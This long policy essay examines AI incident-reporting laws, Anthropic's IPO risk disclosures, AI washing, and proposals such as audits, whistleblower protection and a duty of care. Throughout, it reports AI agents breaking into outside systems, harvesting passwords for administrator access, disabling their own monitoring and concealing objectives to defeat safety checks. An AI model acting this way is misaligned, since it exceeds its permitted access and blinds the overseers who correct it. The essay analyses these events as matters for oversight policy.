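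Lawmakers could close these gaps by requiring companies to report more, but officials would need time to read the reports. Suppose AI developers' models do something they were not supposed to do 2,000 times a year. Most of these events are trivial, such as an agent opening a website it should have left alone, and nobody is hurt that year. But twelve are warnings from which officials could learn how to prevent a disaster. The state has two analysts, who can each investigate 50 reports a year and choose at random if they receive more than 100 in total.

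| What developers must report | Reports | Real warnings among them | Warnings the analysts can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, injuries and catastrophes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break-ins to outside systems | 40 | 9 | 9 |
| Every unauthorized action | 2,000 | 12 | 0.6 |

With the widest definition, the state receives every warning but probably finds at most one. It would help if a question on the form let the analysts safely set aside 1,600 reports, because they could then investigate a quarter of the remaining 400 and expect to find three warnings. To find nine, they would have to investigate 300 reports, which would take six analysts instead of two.

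The middle definition works best here, though it misses three warnings that never left the company's systems, such as an agent disabling its monitoring. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI's count suggests that a definition about this broad would be manageable. Even if all of OpenAI's roughly 80 incidents had happened in one year, it would have filed fewer than two reports a week.

Defining a reportable incident can take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy group, wrote in June that the term still had no settled definition. Companies will also adapt to whatever wording lawmakers choose. If the wording is vague and the fine is large, a cautious company will report everything, much as California businesses put cancer warnings on harmless products. A company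 that fears lawsuits more than fines will decide that doubtful cases don't need to be reported.

### Who reads the reports

Under an earlier version of SB 53, developers would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General. The legislature later chose the Office of Emergency Services to receive them instead. That office coordinates California's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It knows how to alert other agencies quickly, but it needs different expertise to judge whether a model deceived its developer.

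The law also lets the office do little with a report except read it and pass it on. It does not authorize the office to inspect a developer's records, question its staff or order it to fix anything. A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but doesn't have to. The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, observes that "reporting is not response" and that there is no federal plan for what should happen when an AI system becomes dangerously capable.

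Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers say California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information. The office's capacity will matter more if the legislature widens the definition, as several people now want. The Institute for Security and Technology raises a similar concern about a federal proposal to test models before release, which would constrain developers only as far as the testing agency had the staff and tools to keep up. At present, the bigger risk in California is that the office will receive hardly any reports, rather than more than it can handle.

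### Attempts to change the rules

In August, OpenAI told California that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards," according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. A monitoring requirement would address developers' failure to notice incidents, which the current law does not address.

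However, OpenAI defined those incidents narrowly. Constantin reports that the definition covers conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the visa applications, which involved no reported break-in, or agents that attacked only OpenAI's own systems.

According to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026), Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September to draft new safety rules, reviving parts of the stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024. The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting and a power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state consulted the Office of Emergency Services in preparing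 them.

In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone would not have made the July attack reportable, because the attack injured nobody. The bill's more important provision would require companies to disclose incidents in which they lose control of a model. The legislature can take up the bill from January. SB 53 already provides for a yearly review of its definitions, but the review covers only which models and companies the law applies to, not which incidents they must report.

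#### Washington

Congress has not passed a reporting law for AI incidents. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would make companies report dangerous AI behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill."

The White House has moved faster, but without a statute. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, a new presidential task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, Hoefer reports. It put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a way to disclose them. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

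California could make such federal guidance binding. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal standard on incident reporting in place of its own if the federal one is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates California law, even if the standard is only guidance. The disadvantage for California is that the reports might go only to the federal government.

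The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its existing powers to investigate AI developers. It confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). The FTC is therefore investigating both a company that voluntarily disclosed its incidents and one that, according to California, disclosed only some of them. Other developers may conclude that disclosing less is safer, although silence would not protect them from a subpoena.

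### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's November suit tests whether the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance can do what the reporting rule did not. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a public nuisance is a legal wrong that harms a whole community.

Much of the case concerns what OpenAI told the public. The company had said it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments from which they could not cause real damage. The state alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with models it knew to be dangerous. The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's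 own critical systems.

The complaint's heading does not name SB 53. It would be awkward for the state to claim that OpenAI illegally failed to report the July attack, because state officials had said the attack was not reportable. SB 53 could still matter in the case, because California courts let the state treat a violation of another statute as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, and SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk as well as failures to report.

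OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack, the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. His point about other labs has some merit, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems. But it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, which depends on what OpenAI knew when it made them.

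The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its business. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it far more.

If the case goes to trial, the public may learn more about the attack than if SB 53 had covered it. Court records are usually open, but a report to the Office of Emergency Services would have stayed confidential.

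## What AI companies tell investors, and what investors' rules leave out

Anthropic also had to describe its models' break-ins to investors. Before a company sells shares to the public, it must tell buyers about the risks they face, and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on October 26, 2026. Its shares began trading on November 19. Voluntary reports and state laws had already produced much information about the company's models, but a false statement in this filing could cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

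### Five hours of warnings

Anthropic's IPO filing contains about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. At 240 words a minute, Anthropic's would take four hours and 51 minutes to read. Companies going public commonly list a great many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of its filing's 335 pages, whereas SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

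The sentence in Anthropic's SEC filing that made the headlines is about human extinction. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes it. Anthropic wrote that people "both within our organization" and outside it had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence would be equally true if OpenAI wrote it about itself. It also gives no probability, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

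In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. Ortutay suggests almost the opposite, that AI's enormous risk, together with its potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. Both could be right, because buyers can take a warning that a product may be dangerously powerful as a sign that it is powerful, but a one-in-ten chance of extinction would be much harder to use as a selling point.

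Other passages could appear in any technology company's filing. Anthropic might fail to keep important staff, and its software might contain "bugs, errors, or defects". The useful passages describe things that have already happened or that are peculiar to the company:

- During one of the break-ins, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more passwords, changed system settings and reached someone's personal information.
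- Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect misalignment.
- The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".
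- Anthropic has underestimated its need for computing power before. It has now committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, some of which it must pay whatever the demand.

An investor could learn a lot from these passages, but she would have to find them first.

### What a warning protects a company from

Buyers in a public offering have an unusually strong right to sue. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, they can recover losses if the registration statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and they usually don't have to show that they read the document.

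Suppose a company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, the same number and price as Anthropic, but did not mention a serious break-in it knew about. If the price fell to $50 when the news came out, buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion in all. The company could reduce that sum by showing that part of the fall had another cause. If it had added a few paragraphs accurately describing the break-in, buyers could not claim that it had hidden the fact.

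Anthropic also had little choice about mentioning the risk of extinction, because Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, had publicly estimated a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade. The State of AI, a website, observed before the filing that if the company underplayed the danger, Hubinger's estimate would contradict it.

Warnings protect a company's forecasts less in an initial public offering (IPO) than afterward. The 1995 law shields forecasts accompanied by "meaningful" warnings from private lawsuits, but it expressly excludes forecasts made in connection with an IPO. A company going public has to rely instead on "bespeaks caution", a doctrine that judges developed. Under it, a court can dismiss a claim over a forecast if the warnings beside it were specific enough that no reasonable investor would have taken the forecast as a promise.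 Now that Anthropic is a public company, the 1995 law can cover its future forecasts, though the SEC can still act against them.

Neither protection covers a false statement about the present or the past. A company can even mislead investors by warning that something *may* happen when it already has, which is what Facebook's shareholders alleged over Cambridge Analytica. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have had this problem in mind when they stated, as quoted by ABC News, that the company's safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

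Buyers cannot assume the SEC has checked any of this. Anthropic states on the cover, in standard language, that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

### The sentence that changed twice

A company can amend its registration statement until the sale, and Anthropic's most newsworthy disclosure came in an amendment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of a passage about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

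| Filed | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | It had already failed to identify one in time, and "may imminently meet" its safety threshold for such acceleration |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold |

Under Anthropic's safety policy, the threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings the improvement that would have taken two without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. The company can meet the threshold by either observing the doubling or expecting it. In November it relied on expectation, citing future models and its overall rate of progress rather than observations of current models. This is how its report on Claude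 Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, could say that the company did not think that model had met the threshold.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public therefore learned from a document written for share buyers that a leading developer had reached one of its own safety thresholds. Section 11 liability probably helps explain this. It depends on whether a registration statement was accurate when it took effect, so an outdated passage about the threshold would have been a legal risk on the day of the sale.

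Anthropic still did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR, the outside evaluator, says the company's redactions kept it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. Anyone who read only the final version could also have missed how quickly the company's view had changed.

Companies are also under less pressure to update their disclosures after an IPO. A listed company must report certain events within days, including a material cyberattack or a change of auditor, but reaching a safety threshold is not one of them. It can usually leave other developments until its next periodic report, which could be six months away if the SEC adopts half-yearly reporting.

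### Claims that the AI works better than it does

Companies are tempted to exaggerate their use of AI or what it can do. Lawyers call this "AI washing", and the SEC has used its ordinary fraud rules against it.

| Company and date | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | It used AI to turn clients' personal data into investment decisions | It had not developed that ability | $225,000 penalty |
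| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation, January 2025 | Its drive-through system removed the need for people to take orders | Most orders needed human help | Order to stop, no fine |
| Nate's founder, April 2025 | AI completed customers' online purchases | Contract workers completed them by hand | Civil suit and separate criminal charges |

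Nate's founder had raised more than $42 million. In June 2024 the SEC also sued the founder of Joonko, a recruitment company, over claims about its customers, revenue and technology. The SEC's enforcement director called that case "an old school fraud using new school buzzwords". In December 2025 the agency accused several supposed investment clubs of luring people with stock tips they said came from AI.

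In most of these cases the SEC could check a claim against a simple fact, such as whether a person or a program had placed the order. Former employees would know the answer, and a company could not excuse a lie about its AI's current performance by pointing to a general warning that "our AI may not perform as expected."

The large developers' grander claims are much harder to challenge. Anthropic told investors that AI is among "the most consequential technologies in human history". Courts usually hold that no reasonable investor relies on vague optimism of that kind. The Supreme Court also held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A company might therefore be liable for an unjustified opinion that its model is safe, but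 investors would first need to learn what the company knew. California's suit against OpenAI raises a similar question about safety assurances under other laws.

### What the share price can and cannot show

The warnings do not seem to have put many investors off. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion and that its shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price. We can infer little from this about how much the warnings mattered, because there is no market price from before the warnings to compare with. The warnings were also already public, since The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) had reported them on September 29. Investors did react to ordinary business news. Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets on the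 company's future value that news of slower revenue growth reduced its expected value by about 4 percent.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) suggests that investors face a unique challenge in gauging such risks. For the worst of them, a buyer may not even need to try. Suppose an investor can buy a share that will be worth *V* next year or keep cash that will be worth *W*. There is a chance *q* of a catastrophe so severe that neither will be worth anything. She should buy if

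(1 − *q*)*V* > (1 − *q*)*W*,

which is the same as *V* > *W*. The chance of catastrophe drops out, because refusing to buy the share would not protect her from it. A fully informed investor who puts the risk at 20 percent could therefore pay the same price as one who puts it at zero. As DMNews puts it, "Nobody can buy out of the downside."

A smaller disaster, one that ruins the company but leaves other investments intact, should lower its share price, but shareholders still have reason to count only part of the harm. Suppose a developer is worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press, and there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that its models will do $10 trillion of damage to the public.

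| | Loss if the disaster happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| The public | $10 trillion | $10 billion |
| Shareholders | At most $1.75 trillion | At most $1.75 billion |

Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most 0.1 percent of the company's value, which is less than many share prices move in an ordinary hour. If the possible damage rose from $10 trillion to $100 trillion, the public's expected loss would increase tenfold without any change in the shareholders' expected loss.

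This affects what the company has reason to do as well as what it has reason to disclose. Suppose a safeguard would remove the danger for $3 billion a year. It would save the public an expected $10 billion but cost shareholders at least $1.25 billion more than it saved them. Managers who cared only about the share price would reject it, and they could do so while disclosing everything material to an investor. The materiality test from *Basic v. Levinson* would not prevent this, because it covers only the effect on the company.

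The rule did not stop Anthropic from mentioning public harm, but it shaped how the company did so. The passages that Ortutay quotes tend to describe dangerous events as leading to regulation, damage to the company's reputation or lost business. Even a disaster caused by a competitor's model appears as a threat to Anthropic's business, because it could lead to "public backlash" and new rules. Carpenter (2026) noticed in *Anthropic’s IPO statement* that a broader passage, on how AI could concentrate power and corrupt institutions, is on page 186, well outside the risk factors.

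According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Investors might take this to mean that a disaster could bankrupt the company, while the public might worry more that there may be nobody left to compensate them.

### A second document for everyone else

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the prospectus covers the risks AI poses to shareholders but not the harm Anthropic's products could do to other people. With Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks, ranked by severity, that identifies who was harmed. It includes a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on an algorithm, and a Kenyan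 worker who had to label traumatic material. He says the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He proposes that Anthropic fill these gaps with a "Public Risk Statement", which would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

Chakravorti finds a legal basis for the idea in Anthropic's status as a Delaware public benefit corporation. The company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Delaware law already requires it to issue a periodic statement on how it has served those people, though he says Anthropic's disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

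His question about who can overrule the AI is good because a company could answer it with facts. The examples are less helpful. Anthropic did not build the Dutch fraud algorithm, and the Kenyan workers were labeling material for OpenAI. Anthropic could truthfully omit all three cases from an account of its own products, or describe them as industry-wide problems in wording its competitors could copy.

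The liability rules that encourage companies to put too many warnings in a prospectus would also encourage them to put too few in a statement to the public, unless a law specified what the statement had to contain. Anthropic told investors that its most capable models had shown abilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" making weapons. That sentence helps the company if a shareholder sues, because it proves that she was warned, but it could also help the victim of an attack prove that Anthropic foresaw the danger. The company warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

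Enforcement would be weaker too. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to make the company balance its duties, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The Dutch claimant, the Polish doctor and the Kenyan worker would have no such right. They also could not respond as investors do, by refusing to buy, because none of them chose to bear the risk. The statement would be more useful to a regulator or a trade union, which could demand changes on their behalf.

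## Proposals to repair disclosure or replace it

If Anthropic published the public-risk statement that Chakravorti wants, someone would still have to read it, check it and act on it. Most proposed repairs address one of those tasks. Shorter forms and reading software would help readers, and common formats would help the analysts and journalists who read disclosures on others' behalf. Audits and whistleblower protection would help show whether reports are true. Critics who doubt that readers can ever put enough pressure on firms want firms' conduct regulated directly.

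### Forms that do the arithmetic

The Federal Trade Commission's mortgage form helped borrowers find the right figures, but its test did not measure whether anyone chose a better loan. *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing*, by Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse (2011), studied real choices at a chain of payday lenders, which make small loans that borrowers repay from their next paycheck. Many borrowers renew these loans repeatedly and pay a new fee each time. Showing borrowers how the fees add up in dollars reduced their borrowing by about 11 percent over the next four months.

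The SEC lets mutual funds send buyers a summary prospectus of a few pages instead of the full document. In *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, John Beshears and colleagues (2011) gave some people the summary and others the full version, and found no evidence that the summary changed which funds they picked. Some participants were choosing funds to hold for only one month, so they should have avoided those with a large sales charge, but they didn't with either document.

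The payday lenders' customers were given the result of a calculation, while the fund buyers had to work out how a sales charge would affect a one-month investment. Drafters of standard forms should therefore do the arithmetic for readers as well as shorten the forms. Even with the calculation done for them, the payday customers' borrowing fell by only 11 percent.

### Software that reads for people

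A language model could read privacy notices much faster than a person can. Bolun Sun, Yifan Zhou and Haiyun Jiang tested a chatbot that explains privacy policies (*Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents*, 2024). In a study of 100 people, those who used the chatbot scored 2.6 out of 3 on comprehension, compared with 1.8 for those who read unaided. The chatbot users also finished in about a third of the time.

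These participants needed to understand the policy to complete their task. The students who joined NameDrop had no such task, and most would probably have skipped a chatbot just as they skipped the policy. Software would help them only if it ran automatically, for example in a browser that alerted them only when it found an outrageous clause.

Investors have more reason to use such tools. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Alex Kim, Maximilian Muhn and Valeri Nikolaev (2023) had a language model summarize companies' annual reports and conference calls. The summaries were far shorter than the originals, and their tone better explained how share prices moved, which suggests that the model had removed mostly padding. But a summary can also omit an important sentence. Baxter's warning about its infusion pumps was a small change in a long report, so an investor would have done better to ask the software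 what had changed since the previous year's report.

#### Companies that write for machines

Companies also know that software reads their filings. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, by Sean Cao, Wei Jiang, Baozhong Yang and Alan Zhang (2023), reports that automated downloads of company filings rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. It also shows that companies that could expect many such downloads made their filings easier for a program to process, which helps everyone who uses software to read them.

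They also changed their vocabulary. Many programs judged a report's tone by counting words from a list. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in finance, and traders soon used it in their programs. Companies with many machine readers then began to use fewer words from that list relative to negative words found only in an older, general dictionary. If a 50,000-word report contains 1,000 listed words, its score is 2 percent. If the company replaces 200 of them with milder synonyms, the score drops to 1.6 percent even though its business has not improved.

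Synonyms are less likely to distort a modern language model's results because it doesn't rely on a fixed list of words. But a company can run its draft through the same models that investors use and revise it until the summary sounds reassuring. Software reduces the work of reading disclosures without changing the company's reasons for being vague.

### Common formats and a public database

Publishing reports in one place can help even if their content stays the same. The SEC moved companies onto EDGAR, its online database, in stages between 1993 and 1996. In *Informing the Market* (2020), Meng Gao and Jiekun Huang compared companies already on EDGAR with those still waiting. Once a company's filings were online, individual investors' trades became better predictors of its later returns, and analysts produced more information about it.

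Standardizing the data had a less encouraging start. In 2009 the SEC began phasing in a requirement that companies add machine-readable tags to the figures in their accounts. Elizabeth Blankespoor, Brian Miller and Hal White (2014), in *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate*, found that shares became more expensive to trade around the first tagged annual reports. The likely reason is that investors with the right software gained an advantage over others. That effect may have faded as the software spread, but it shows that a format designed for intermediaries helps ordinary people only if some intermediaries work for them.

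AI developers' model reports would benefit from both reforms. Suppose a state database had a row for each model and columns for the test used, the score, the developer's own danger threshold and who ran the test. OpenAI's missing risk tiers would have appeared as blank cells on the day of release, and the Midas Project would not have had to find them by comparing documents. New York's regulator could already require something like this. But a standard table might have no column for a new danger, so developers would still need to write some prose.

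### Auditors for AI developers

Even a complete and readable database could contain false or selective entries, so lawmakers have considered outside audits, but they have disagreed about whether to require them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the think tank CSIS, reports that California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's original RAISE Act also included an audit requirement, as well as a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended Act dropped both.

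Illinois kept the audit requirement. The bill, as published by the Illinois General Assembly after the Senate's amendments, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. State officials also receive the redacted version, so they may learn less than the auditor did.

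A compliance audit is also narrower than a safety audit. The imaginary developer Birch, which promised only "appropriate evaluation" of chemical risks, could easily pass a compliance audit because the auditor would have little to test its conduct against.

#### What auditors need to see

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only query a model will miss important flaws. They want auditors to have access to the model's internal workings and the developer's records of its training and testing. Illinois promises access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. That phrase could cover all of this, but a developer worried about trade secrets may interpret it more narrowly.

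#### Whether enough good auditors exist

The Illinois law requires auditors to have expertise in frontier model safety, and the first audits are due from January 2028, as Levi and colleagues note. California is trying to create a supply of auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. A law signed in September, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for recognizing "independent verification organizations". A company may pay one of these organizations market rates to assess it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues the company over harm from its AI, a court can consider the audit but need not treat it as conclusive.

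A companion law creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling any state-required audit of an AI system, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to discourage them from going easy on a future employer.

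The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of the register as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative testified that AI auditing has no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, so a register could make poor auditors look respectable. The objection is serious because the register will open only a year after the state's criteria are due, but it is also a reason to write the standards sooner.

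Supporters compare AI auditors to accounting firms. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which advised on the bills, cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, as proof that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. But the threat of ruin did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. An AI auditor may be under more pressure to keep each client than an accounting firm with thousands of them. If ten developers each need one audit a year and five firms share the work equally, a firm that loses one client loses half its AI audit business.

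The experiment in Gujarat suggests a remedy, since auditors there reported more honestly when the factory neither chose nor paid them. Illinois already requires large developers to share the state's costs of administering the Act. Legislators could add auditors' fees to those costs and let the agency assign the auditors. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, though, because few firms may be competent to audit any given model.

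#### Testing by the state

*New York will independently test AI models* (Shanklin, 2026) reported in November that a state research center would check AI companies' work instead of taking their word for it. A public tester does not have to please developers to get its next contract, but it may still need their cooperation to access unreleased models.

The office overseeing the RAISE Act will also need staff. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that it made its first full-time hire in September, just over three months before the law takes effect. A proposed second version of the Act would bring back independent audits, this time by state-licensed auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would also give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models,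 and could limit the computing power they use.

### Employees who report concerns

Employees can see things that a visiting auditor may miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of the cases, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC. The prospect of a reward made a difference. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

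SB 53 protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but critics say it protects too few. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, found that amendments in early September 2025 narrowed the protection to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and board members. Comparable laws for aviation, cars and railroads protect contractors and let workers report any safety hazard, whether or not it has hurt anyone.

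LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the law somewhat broader than the newspaper's account suggests. Under California's general whistleblower law, any employee can report a suspected violation of SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore tell the Attorney General that her employer had skipped a test it promised to run, but she might not be protected if she reported a dangerous practice that broke no promise or law. Even a member of the safety team would have to show a substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", and LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall short of the Act's threshold of more than 50.

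Contractors and outside evaluators have no protection in either case, although AI companies often hire contractors to search for flaws in models. The maximum state fine for retaliation is $10,000, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in less than 11 minutes. The employee could sue, but lawyers disagree about whether she would be entitled to damages. LawAI expects that she would, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the lack of compensatory and punitive damages. That uncertainty may deter someone whose career is at stake.

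Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defends the narrower version. Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, told San Francisco Public Press that wider protection would let more people use it unfairly against companies, and that the companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. But a law can protect secrets by limiting whom a worker may tell, as SB 53 already does by protecting reports to officials and managers but not to journalists. Trade secrets are therefore a weak reason to exclude contractors who report to the Attorney General.

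### Limiting fees instead of disclosing them

Lauren Willis would not rely on any of these repairs alone. In The Regulatory Review, she calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating" and warns that legislators who pass a disclosure law can pretend to have solved the problem. The best evidence for her view comes from a law that combined disclosure with regulation.

The Credit CARD Act of 2009 limited the fees that US card companies could charge, such as those for paying late or exceeding a credit limit. It also required monthly statements to show the monthly payment that would clear the debt in three years, and how much interest this would save compared with making minimum payments. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Sumit Agarwal, Souphala Chomsisengphet, Neale Mahoney and Johannes Stroebel (2015) measured the effects of both provisions, using records of 160 million accounts to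 compare consumer cards with small-business cards, which the Act did not cover.

| | Fee limits | Repayment disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | Borrowing costs fell by 1.6 percent of the average balance per year | The share of accounts paying the three-year amount rose by about half a percentage point |
| Wider effect | Consumers saved an estimated $11.9 billion a year | No detectable change in overall payments |

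Borrowers with low credit scores gained most from the fee limits, saving more than 5.3 percent of their balances, or $53 a year on a debt of $1,000. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that card companies had made up the lost revenue by raising interest rates or lending less. This is probably because customers had paid little attention to these fees when choosing a card, so companies had not competed to lower them.

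The comparison is imperfect because the fee limits and the disclosure addressed different problems, and stopping a company from charging $39 is easier than persuading a family to repay its debts faster. Still, card companies had been disclosing their fees for decades, and the savings came only when Congress limited those fees.

A cap can also reduce access to credit. In 2021 Illinois limited the annual interest rate on consumer loans to 36 percent. In *Credit for Me but Not for Thee*, Brandon Bolen, Gregory Elliehausen and Thomas Miller (2023) estimated that the number of loans to borrowers with poor credit fell by 44 percent. Some of the people who went without loans may have been better off, but legislators still need to distinguish a cap that removes an overlooked fee from one that makes small loans unprofitable.

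Willis has proposed a rule that would require less of this knowledge. A firm would have to demonstrate that its customers understand the important features of a product, or at least use it suitably. If the rule required 80 percent of borrowers to know about a balloon payment, even the best mortgage form in the Federal Trade Commission's test would have failed, because 30 percent of borrowers overlooked the payment. The lender would then have to find a better way to explain the payment, or drop it from the loan.

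### A duty of care for AI developers

The closest equivalent for AI is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. US senators were negotiating one in September 2026. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, Rozen reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026). The government could block the release of certain models, with a role for the federal courts. The commerce secretary could also demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

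A duty of care would remove much of the advantage of vague promises. If Birch released a model without testing it, a court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have done the same, regardless of what Birch had promised.

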